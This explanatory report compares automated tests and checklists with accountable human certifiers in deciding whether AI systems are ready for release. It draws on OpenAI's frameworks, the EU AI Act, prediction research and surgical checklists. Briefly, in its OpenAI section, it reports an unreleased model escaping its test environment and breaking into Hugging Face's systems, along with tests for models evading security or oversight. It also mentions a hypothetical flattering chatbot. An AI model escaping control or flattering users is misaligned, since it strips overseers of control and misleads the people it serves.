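# Human judgement and automated checklists in deciding whether an AI system is ready for release

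## What goes into a release or certification decision

A release decision is the choice to make an AI system, or an update to one, available to a company's staff, to selected users or to the public. Developers mostly make this choice themselves, using evidence gathered by their own employees. For some systems, the law also requires certification, a formal statement by a person or body with recognised authority that the system meets stated requirements. For example, a company that sells face-recognition software in the European Union may need a certificate from an outside assessor.

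Release and certification decisions both depend partly on test results and partly on the judgement of people who can refuse approval. Companies and legislators weigh the two quite differently, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell how much each counts.

### Basic terms

OpenAI's Astra, a model from 2026, illustrates most of the vocabulary. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability on the company's scale. On 1 September, it said that a group of testers would be first to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Two days later, in *Safety overview* (2026), it announced the model's broad release, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Giving the testers access and giving the public access were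 separate release decisions about the same model.

A metric is a number that a test produces about a system, such as the share of simulated computer networks that a model breaks into. A threshold is a value of that metric, fixed in advance, that triggers a decision or a requirement. For example, a developer might decide before testing to require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 20 per cent. OpenAI uses the word "threshold" more loosely. Its "Critical" threshold for hacking is a written description, roughly of a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Somebody has to decide whether a model's scores show that it fits this description. The rest of this report calls these written descriptions "capability levels".

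A gate is a point in development that a system may not pass until stated conditions are met. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that one gate required an evaluation of Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before more of the company's staff could use it.

A certifier is a person, inside or outside the company, whose named approval is needed before release or certification. The head of safety at a firm that makes a medical chatbot is a certifier if the chatbot cannot be released without her approval, but not if she can only advise. Her sign-off is the recorded approval, such as a dated entry under her name for one particular version of the chatbot.

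Undisclosed uncertainty is a doubt or gap in knowledge about a system that is left out of the evidence given to the decision maker. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model scored well on a safety test because the questions were in its training data. She mentions this to a colleague, who then writes a summary that includes only the score. The person who approves the release doesn't know the score is in doubt, even though nobody has lied.

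### Three things called a checklist

Broadly, a checklist is a fixed list of items that people or software confirm before a system moves to the next stage. The term covers at least three different things, and people arguing about checklists often misunderstand each other because one side is thinking of a pilot's card and the other of a compliance binder.

The pilot's card guards against forgetting steps. An AI team might use a similar list to confirm that the filters against misuse are switched on, that monitoring covers the new version, and that engineers can restore the old version quickly. Each item has a yes or no answer, and software can check many of them.

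The compliance binder lists the documents that must exist. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on catastrophic risk, staff compile a Capabilities Report on what a model can do. If the model is risky enough to need safeguards, they also compile a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the measures against each possibility, how well those measures work, and the risk that remains. The Safeguards Report should also include "any notable limitations with the information provided". Staff are therefore asked to disclose uncertainty, but a reviewer who confirms only that the report exists will not learn whether they did.

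With a scored rubric, an assessor rates a system on several dimensions, and the ratings inform a decision. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission to an OECD reporting scheme, describes "structured scorecards" that the company uses at various stages of development and deployment to decide which risks to work on first. A person often has to choose the ratings, so a rubric can depend a good deal on judgement even though it looks as objective as a list of steps.

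### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Other procedures cover lesser faults, such as a chatbot giving poor legal advice. The framework applies to an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

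The process begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability level. The results go into the Capabilities Report, which is sent to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached the level, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour or laboratory studies by outside evaluators.

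OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for a model at the "Critical" level. The advisory group therefore also reads the Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, request more evidence on the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

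Test scores are only a starting point for discussion in this process. OpenAI writes that the finding on capability levels "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about the quality of the tests. If every score stays below its indicative threshold, the advisory group "may" conclude that no action is needed, but it can also keep investigating. OpenAI followed this pattern in the Astra announcement in August, citing both test results and expert assessments for its conclusion.

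The certifier is harder to identify. The advisory group has the expertise, but it only recommends, and under the framework's wording leadership could reject a recommendation to hold a model back. Leadership is therefore the certifier in the strict sense, and it also answers for the company's revenue. The board committee is further from commercial pressure. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" that extends to halting the release of models. If so, it has more power than the framework's word "oversight" suggests, although a power to halt releases is still weaker than a requirement that the committee approve each one.

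Other employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive material. They can also report suspected breaches of the policy.

### From research to staff use to release

For years, the public release was the one that mattered. OpenAI's more recent documents also treat moving a system from research to staff use as a serious decision.

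In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU. The company sorts models into risk tiers and asks whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it is, OpenAI may approve the model for further development and internal use, and may deploy it. If not, OpenAI holds the model back until further measures reduce the risk. Staff must write down why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. This is useful because they record in advance what would change their minds. The policy also covers much smaller disasters than the older one, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. However, it covers internal use more narrowly, applying only in some cases and only to risks from a model getting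 round human oversight.

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accident led OpenAI to revise its approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a safety review before each move to the next stage, which must cover both the model and the safeguards around it.

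Reviewers look for different things at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI can no longer rely mainly on isolation. Before that step, it tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. One method is to replay records of real programming sessions and see what the model does. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations. For the most advanced models, it also runs a fresh round of automated attacks and publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The most capable models also go to outside testers, and staff review the warnings that monitoring raised while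 employees were using the model.

OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short. Human review of these decisions is less firmly required than the tests. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, not that it must, and that the board committee keeps its oversight role.

None of this has yet replaced the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI is rewriting it. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would "evolve" it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite and noted that the document mostly dates from 2023. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the journalist Constantin (2026) wrote that the rewrite was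 urgent partly because OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. Yet in September OpenAI still classified Astra under the existing framework, and Lehane still cited it as the policy that requires the company to slow or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough. At the end of that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for its newer practices, with safety cases (structured written arguments that a system is safe enough) as a long-term aim. The April 2025 version therefore appears to still be in use.

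It is less clear who does the work under it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Certification under the EU AI Act

OpenAI can change the rules it wrote for itself, but a company that sells a "high-risk" AI system in the European Union must follow the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act sets requirements for such systems on matters like data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The provider must show that the system meets these requirements before putting it on the market. The Act calls this a conformity assessment, and there are two routes.

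On the first route, the provider assesses itself. It checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it. This is certification only in a weak sense, because the company making the declaration also wants to sell the product.

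On the second route, a notified body does the checking. This is an outside assessor that a national authority has designated for the purpose. It examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, can ask for more evidence or further tests, and either issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons.

The route depends mainly on what the system is for.

| High-risk system | Route | Rules apply from |
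|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition or emotion recognition, where the provider has fully applied recognised EU standards | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems where such standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | Self-assessment | 2 December 2027 |
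| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The procedure under the product's own law, normally with a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The Act originally set earlier dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The dates in the table come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. On that timetable, no provider has yet had to complete either route.

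Self-assessment is thus the rule for most of the listed uses, some of which can determine whether a person gets a job or a loan. Large general-purpose models such as OpenAI's come under a separate part of the Act and follow neither route. The Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks but not to obtain a certificate before release, so the company decides whether to release them.

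A release decision is easy when the test results and the certifier's judgement agree, but when they disagree, whoever decides has to settle which should prevail. A certifier may want to release a system that missed a threshold because she thinks the test was badly designed. Or the scores may all be fine while an experienced tester feels that something is off but cannot say what, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

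## The case for letting fixed tests and checklists decide

When a certifier and a test result disagree, people who favour fixed rules would follow the test result. In the strongest form of their argument, experts still choose what to measure and make sure the measurements are sound, but a rule written beforehand should then determine the decision.

### The argument

The argument has four premises: fixed rules are consistent, people can inspect them, a company can set them before anyone knows the result, and they often predict better than experts do.

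Consistency matters because a certifier may refuse a chatbot on Friday that she would have approved on Tuesday, perhaps because she has just read about an accident at another company. Psychologists have measured how much this kind of variation worsens predictions. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies in which researchers worked out how a judge weighed the evidence across many cases, then replaced the judge with a formula that imitated that weighting. The formula usually predicted better than the judge, as it did for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who were trying to tell neurosis from psychosis. Formulas with random weights did about as well as the imitations, provided that each factor counted in the right direction. So the judges' weighting added little, and most of the gain came from looking at relevant factors and weighing them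 the same way in every case.

A written rule is also much easier to inspect and challenge than a certifier's overall impression. If a company requires that a medical chatbot miss fewer than 2 per cent of emergencies in a test, a doctor can object that 2 per cent is too many or that the test contains no children. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to share out cuts to fellowships, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

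Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for a team's wish to release to influence the standard. Suppose a team agrees in March that a model's error rate must be below 5 per cent in every country, and in June the model scores 5.4 per cent in Portugal. Someone will point out that the Portuguese questions were unusually hard and that a fix could follow in July. This may well be true, but nobody would have looked for flaws in the test if the score had been 4.6 per cent. In March, the team could discuss acceptable risk more honestly because it did not know which threshold would delay its product. A company can still change a threshold when a competitor releases first, but it has to change a written rule to do so, and other people may notice.

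### Evidence that rules predict better than experts

Every release decision involves a prediction about how a system will behave once people use it. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people: clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the evidence and forms a view, and statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines the evidence. The statistical method did as well or better in all of the roughly 20 comparisons that existed by 1954, according to Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

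Some of the formulas were very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois prisoners released on parole. He listed 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable for each man. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

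More information did not necessarily help the experts either. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school records, personality questionnaires and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

The largest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. It found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. In the main count, the mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies, the expert in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 65. (The earlier summary by Grove and Meehl gave 64, 8 and 64.) "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as being right 60 rather than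 50 per cent of the time. The experts' training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies in which they did clearly better had nothing obvious in common.

Almost half the studies were close to a tie, so formulas do not usually beat experts by a wide margin. Grove and Meehl count ties in favour of the formula because it is generally cheaper. For AI, the cost depends on the test. An automated set of questions may cost very little to run again, while a laboratory study of whether a model helps people make a weapon could be expensive.

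Dawes argues that experts lose to formulas because people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. His best example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom had died. Doctors examined their biopsies, rated several features, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall rating did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did.

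The formula can be simple. Dawes compared human judges with formulas that put every factor on a common scale and gave each the same weight. The equal-weight formula did better in all five studies he reports. The widest gap was in predicting how academic staff would later rate graduate students at Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, compared with 0.48 for the formula (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). However, the committee's figure comes from only 23 students.

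This research applies to AI companies that call their decisions evidence-based. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about capability levels is clinical prediction in Meehl's sense, even when most of the evidence is test scores, because people combine the scores in their heads. Grove and Meehl reject using both a formula and expert judgement to decide individual cases. If the two agree, the expert has added nothing to the decision, and if they disagree, the company has to follow one of them. Based on the 136 studies, Grove and Meehl would follow the formula.

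### Evidence that checklists prevent harm

Unlike a formula, a checklist such as the pilot's card makes no prediction, so the case for using one needs separate evidence. The best-known evidence comes from surgery.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff confirmed aloud, for example, that they had the right patient and had counted the sponges. The study compared about 3,700 patients before the change with about 3,950 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

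Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals that adopted checklists as the province began to require them. They compared outcomes for more than 200,000 operations in the three months before and after each hospital adopted its checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither difference was statistically significant.

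The results may have differed for several reasons. The eight hospitals had volunteered, and researchers helped them introduce the checklist and collected data on site. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used theirs, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. But staff can tick a box without having the conversation it stands for. In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many staff had probably not really used the checklist. Ontario also had less room to improve, because its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it. The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and staff knew that researchers were watching.

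The two studies are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. For AI releases, the Ontario result is a reason to be cautious about checklist items that depend on people's attention. Software can confirm that monitoring is switched on even if nobody is paying attention, but an item such as "the team has discussed its remaining concerns" is useful only if the team has that discussion.

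### Scoring a machine-learning system

Software engineers have tried to express readiness as a number. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), an influential early attempt from Google, set out a rubric of 28 tests for machine-learning systems, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. It drew on products such as software that predicts which advertisements people will click, well before companies were releasing chatbots to the public. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly.

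The final score is the lowest of the four area scores. Take an invented team that has built a spam filter and is strong everywhere except in monitoring:

| Area | Tests automated | Tests run by hand | Tests not run | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Model development | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The team's score is 1, which falls in a band where Breck and colleagues warn of possible "serious holes in reliability". An average across the areas would be about 4.4, in the band they consider suitable for mission-critical systems. The team cannot raise its score by automating another data test, however easy that would be. It has to work on monitoring, which is sensible because spammers change their methods and an unmonitored filter could be failing for weeks before anyone notices.

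Breck and colleagues went through the rubric with 36 Google teams and found gaps even among experts. One team discovered that a thousand-line file preparing its data had no tests. Another realised that it could not tell if its global service was giving poor results in a single country. These examples show how a list can help competent people notice what they have missed, though the gaps came to light in structured interviews, so the interviewers may deserve some of the credit.

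A weakness of the score as a basis for release is that it measures how thoroughly a team tests its system rather than how well the system behaves. Breck and colleagues checked their interpretation of the scores against several of Google's systems and found that it generally matched people's impressions of them, but they did not show that systems with high scores failed less often.

One of the 28 tests, however, requires an automated system to approve or veto each newly trained model before it handles real traffic. The rubric suggests thresholds for particular groups of users, such as an error rate below 5 per cent and a change of less than 1 per cent from the previous version.

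More recent checklists cover chatbots and similar products. *A State-of-the-practice Release-readiness Checklist for Generative AI-based Software Products* (Patel, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 65 blog posts, talks and similar sources from 44 organisations. One item tells a team to retest all its prompts when it changes the underlying model, because the old instructions may not work with the new model. A team could easily forget this step, and it is simple to check whether it was done. Another item tells the team to evaluate performance before deployment and suggests human reviewers for nuances that automated metrics miss, so a team can't complete it without using judgement. The checklist is a useful record of what companies say they do, but it comes with no evidence that products which pass it cause less harm.

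### A proposal for certifying aircraft software

In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose a single score for certification. Their scheme covers only aircraft systems whose failure would have minor effects and whose models stop learning before entering service. They try it on Air Sight, which identifies military and civilian vehicles in images from surveillance aircraft.

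The process starts by classifying the system by how critical it is, how much it does without human supervision, and how complex its model is. This classification helps set the weights. People and software then score the work in four areas from 0 to 100, and the final score is the weighted sum.

| Area | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
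| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management (control of versions and changes) | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| **Total** | | | **74.7** |

The total corresponds to one of five confidence levels. A score of 90 or more means "optimal" assurance, 80 to 90 "strong", 70 to 80 "moderate", 60 to 70 "limited", and anything lower "insufficient". Air Sight therefore gets "moderate", which means it meets the criteria but should have periodic reviews.

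Software does the repetitive work, such as measuring accuracy, checking the data for anomalies, and testing the model on blurred or noisy images. People assess the less clear-cut questions by reviewing documents, examining how the system handles ambiguous cases, and watching operators use it in simulations. Most of their findings also enter the total as scores. After certification, some changes trigger a new assessment, including a shift of more than 30 per cent in the data. The proposal does not specify whether anyone could refuse a certificate to a system with a high enough total.

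That omission matters because the total hides a serious problem. Air Sight scored only 52 for usability because operators struggled to interpret its decisions in complex, fast-changing situations. Quality assurance as a whole scored 52.5, which would count as "insufficient" on its own. If Sridhar and colleagues had taken the lowest area score, as the ML Test Score does, Air Sight would have failed. A weighted sum lets good detection offset poor usability, even though good detection does little to help an operator who misreads the display.

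### Whether AI releases meet the conditions

The prediction studies have a limited scope. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout claim that formulas are at least as reliable as experts who have the same evidence. This is one of the strongest claims made for formulas, but Bishop and Trout limit it to "problems of social prediction". Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, writes that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and judging each method by its average performance over many cases.

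Under these conditions, Recht argues, the rule wins almost by definition. Each prediction is scored once the outcome is known, and a method's overall result is its average score. Suppose a company has released 100 updates with identical test results, and 90 were harmless. A rule that predicts "harmless" every time is right in 90 per cent of cases. An expert who sees only the same test results can't tell the ten bad updates from the others, so any update she flags is nine times as likely to be harmless as harmful. She can do better than the rule only if she knows something that the rule doesn't use.

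Some AI releases are like this. A company that retrains its spam filter every night has thousands of similar cases and learns within days whether each version worked. Having a senior manager approve every version on instinct would be hard to justify.

Dawes notes that a formula needs as many as 15 or 20 past cases for each factor before carefully fitted weights do better than equal ones. A developer fitting a formula to ten safety metrics would therefore need 150 to 200 earlier major releases with known outcomes, and no developer has close to that many comparable frontier models. Each new model differs from the last in its abilities and safeguards, and serious misuse may take months to come to light. A developer that holds a model back never finds out whether the release would have gone well.

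Defenders of fixed rules can reasonably reply that a shortage of past cases hurts experts too, since people develop reliable intuition only where they can learn from results, and that weighting factors equally requires no past outcomes. Dawes describes how the police in Denver chose a new bullet in the 1970s, when the two sides could not agree on how to balance stopping power against the risk of injury. Researchers asked policymakers which qualities mattered, asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on them, and weighted the qualities equally. The chosen bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and everyone accepted it. A company could do something similar with safety metrics.

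However, Denver was choosing the best of several bullets, while a release decision is usually about whether one system is good enough. Critics raised a version of this problem at the time, and Dawes answered that most social choices are comparative. That answer works well for university admissions but poorly for AI releases. Small changes in weights often leave a ranking intact, but they can easily push a single system across a threshold. If Sridhar and colleagues had swapped the weights for verification and quality assurance, the same Air Sight system would have scored 69.1 in total and its assurance would have been only "limited".

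The people who design certification schemes seem to recognise these limits. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) present an audit catalogue that the testing company TÜV Austria developed with a university. They restrict it to low-risk systems that learn from labelled examples, partly because these systems' tasks are defined clearly enough for assessors to write precise rules. Even so, they write that auditors' experienced judgement is crucial to most certification.

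### The broken leg

Meehl described the best-known exception to his own argument. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table still gives 90 per cent, while anyone who knows about the leg would put the chance near zero.

AI releases can also have broken-leg cases, in which a fact the rule doesn't cover makes its result clearly wrong. An engineer might discover an hour before launch that the safety tests ran on last month's version of the model. Every score is above its threshold, but none of them applies to the version the company is about to release. Any sensible defender of fixed rules would want to stop the launch.

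They reply that experts see broken legs far too often. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, so they could have spotted exceptions. If they had been good at it, they would have won many more than 8 of the 136 comparisons. People also remember the formula's mistakes better than their own. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", although the formula had been more accurate than the clinicians it was tested against.

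Meehl's answer was that when an expert claims to have noticed something unusual, someone should record the claim and check how often such claims turn out to be right. This favours exceptions that other people can verify. The engineer with the wrong model version can show her colleagues the log, but the testers who felt that something was off about GPT-4o had nothing comparable to show. A strict defender of fixed rules would therefore have released the update despite their doubts.

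Yet the reply holds only if all mistakes count equally, and in a release decision they rarely do. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between rules and doctors largely to how readily each diagnoses a disease, and concludes that the better choice depends on the benefits and harms of correct diagnoses and false alarms. Suppose a certifier blocks ten releases that passed every test, and she is right about only one of them. By Meehl's count she has a poor record. But if each of the nine mistakes delayed a release by a week and the tenth release would have caused a serious accident, the company may still be better off for listening to her.

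## The case for leaving the decision to an accountable person

People who would leave the decision to a certifier still want her to consider the tests. In the strongest form of their view, she reads every result, asks for more evidence where she needs it, decides, writes down her reasons and answers for the outcome. She can refuse a model that passed every test or, if she can justify it, approve one that missed a threshold.

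### Noticing, weighing and answering

Supporters of this view tend to run three arguments together, although any one of them could be right if the other two were wrong.

The first argument is that a person can notice things that nobody thought to put on the checklist. Suppose a certifier tries out a tutoring chatbot and finds that it praises every essay she submits, even when the text is copied from a product label. No item on the checklist mentions praise, but she has learned something important about the product. The argument depends on people noticing such things often enough to make up for their false alarms, and evidence could show that they don't.

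Another argument is that release decisions can require weighing harms and benefits that share no common unit. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, describe such a conflict in chatbots that people use for mental health support. A chatbot should not act as an unlicensed therapist, but one that answers every mention of suicide with a stock disclaimer may fail someone in a crisis. A stricter filter reduces dangerous advice but turns more people away, and no test can show what balance between the two is right.

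Defenders of fixed rules can fairly reply that a committee could decide in advance how to weigh the harms and benefits, as Denver did when it weighted the qualities of its bullets equally. But the committee would then be making the judgement itself, before anyone knew what the model was like. So the argument shows that somebody has to weigh the harms and benefits, but not that they have to do it on the day of release.

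If a model harms people, they can reasonably ask who decided to release it and why. A person who certified the release can explain her decision, and she can lose her job or, in some cases, end up in court over it. But when a company releases a model because every score was high enough, one employee wrote the test, another chose the threshold and a third ran the software, and each can truthfully say that the decision was not theirs. This argument holds even if the certifier predicts no better than a formula and follows the scores every time, because knowing that she must defend the decision gives her a reason to check them.

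These arguments also support choosing different people. A junior tester who has spent months reading the model's replies may be the best person to notice something odd. Whoever weighs harms to the public should have values the public has some reason to accept, and whoever is held accountable needs to be senior enough to stop a launch. A company that appoints one certifier should not assume that she meets all these requirements.

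### When expert intuition deserves trust

The noticing argument depends on whether an expert's sense that something is wrong is worth acting on, and the studies favouring formulas suggest that it often isn't. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when it is. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is flawed, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree on many issues but mostly agreed.

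Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer dependable signs of what is happening or about to happen, even if the expert cannot name them. The expert must also have had enough practice to learn those signs, with quick and clear feedback. A burning building usually shows signs that it will collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Share prices don't meet the first condition, because a price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

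Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and worked out which signs they were using, including some that no medical or nursing publication had yet described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses were able to develop this skill because infected babies do show signs, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn them.

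Long experience is not enough for good judgement if the environment is irregular. Kahneman and Klein cite research in which highly educated political experts made long-term forecasts no better than those of newspaper readers. Feedback can also be misleading. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

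An intuition based on skill and one based on a misleading first impression feel the same to the person having them, so confidence is a poor guide to which kind it is. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend looking at the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

### What a certifier of AI models can judge

Kahneman and Klein did not discuss AI releases, but their conditions separate the judgements a certifier makes fairly well.

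| Judgement | Dependable signs? | Practice with quick feedback? | Does intuition deserve trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This test result looks like a mistake | Yes | Yes, because engineers can rerun the test | Yes |
| This version's replies are unlike those of earlier versions | Yes | Yes, for people who read replies every day | Yes, as a reason to investigate |
| An attacker could get round this filter | Usually | Yes, because testers can try it | Yes, for experienced testers |
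| Criminals will do serious harm with this model within a year | Few | No, because cases are rare and come to light late | No |
| This new kind of model is hiding its aims | Unknown | Hardly any | No |

A certifier may be excellent at the judgements near the top of the table and no better than anyone else at those near the bottom. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. Their example is auditors, who may be skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much less so with signs of fraud. A security tester who has broken hundreds of filters has good reason to be confident about filters. If her employer then asks whether the public will be safe, she has had almost no feedback on forecasts of that kind, but she may feel just as confident.

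A certifier's judgement can also affect the evidence she later uses to check it. Suppose she orders close monitoring of a model she distrusts and routine checks of one she likes. Staff will probably find more incidents with the first model because more of them are looking, and she will conclude that her instincts were right.

The testers who felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update have more support under Kahneman and Klein's view of expertise than under Meehl's standard. Kahneman and Klein regard recognising that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. An expert does this by comparing the case with patterns she has seen many times. Predicting what the abnormality will do to millions of users is a separate task, one the testers had little practice at. Their unease was a good reason to stop and investigate, but not enough to establish that the update was harmful.

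A certifier's intuition therefore deserves least trust on the most serious judgements, but a formula would not necessarily do better. Kahneman and Klein accept that formulas beat people where the signs are weak, because a formula uses weak signs consistently. But they also accept that a good formula needs the right list of factors, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change quickly. Releases of the most advanced models meet few of these requirements. Neither certifiers nor formulas have a record of forecasting catastrophic misuse that justifies much trust, so the case for the certifier has to rest on a person's ability to weigh competing considerations and be held accountable for the decision.

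### Effective challenge in banking

Banks have had to define a similar role because they use mathematical models to decide, for example, whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. In 2011, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, set out what they expected in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

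The regulators asked for independence, competence and standing. Challengers should generally not have built the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Banks could support independence by separating reporting lines and basing challengers' pay on the quality of their reviews, but the regulators wanted it "judged by actions and outcomes". They were also wary of relying on a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

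Competence covered technical skill and knowledge of the business in which the bank would use the model. The model's developer was an important source of information, but challengers could not rely on the developer alone.

Challengers needed explicit authority to question developers and escalate problems, and a boss with enough influence to get the problems fixed. A bank could demonstrate this influence by citing cases in which it had changed a model, or how it used one, because of a review. If a review found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use or tightly restrict it until it had resolved them, and to reject the model if they were too severe to fix.

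On 17 April 2026 the regulators, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the expectation that those who provide it have expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. It is looser in other ways, as it puts the rigour of a review above the bank's organisational structure, no longer mentions pay, and accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before the review is complete, with extra controls. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance.

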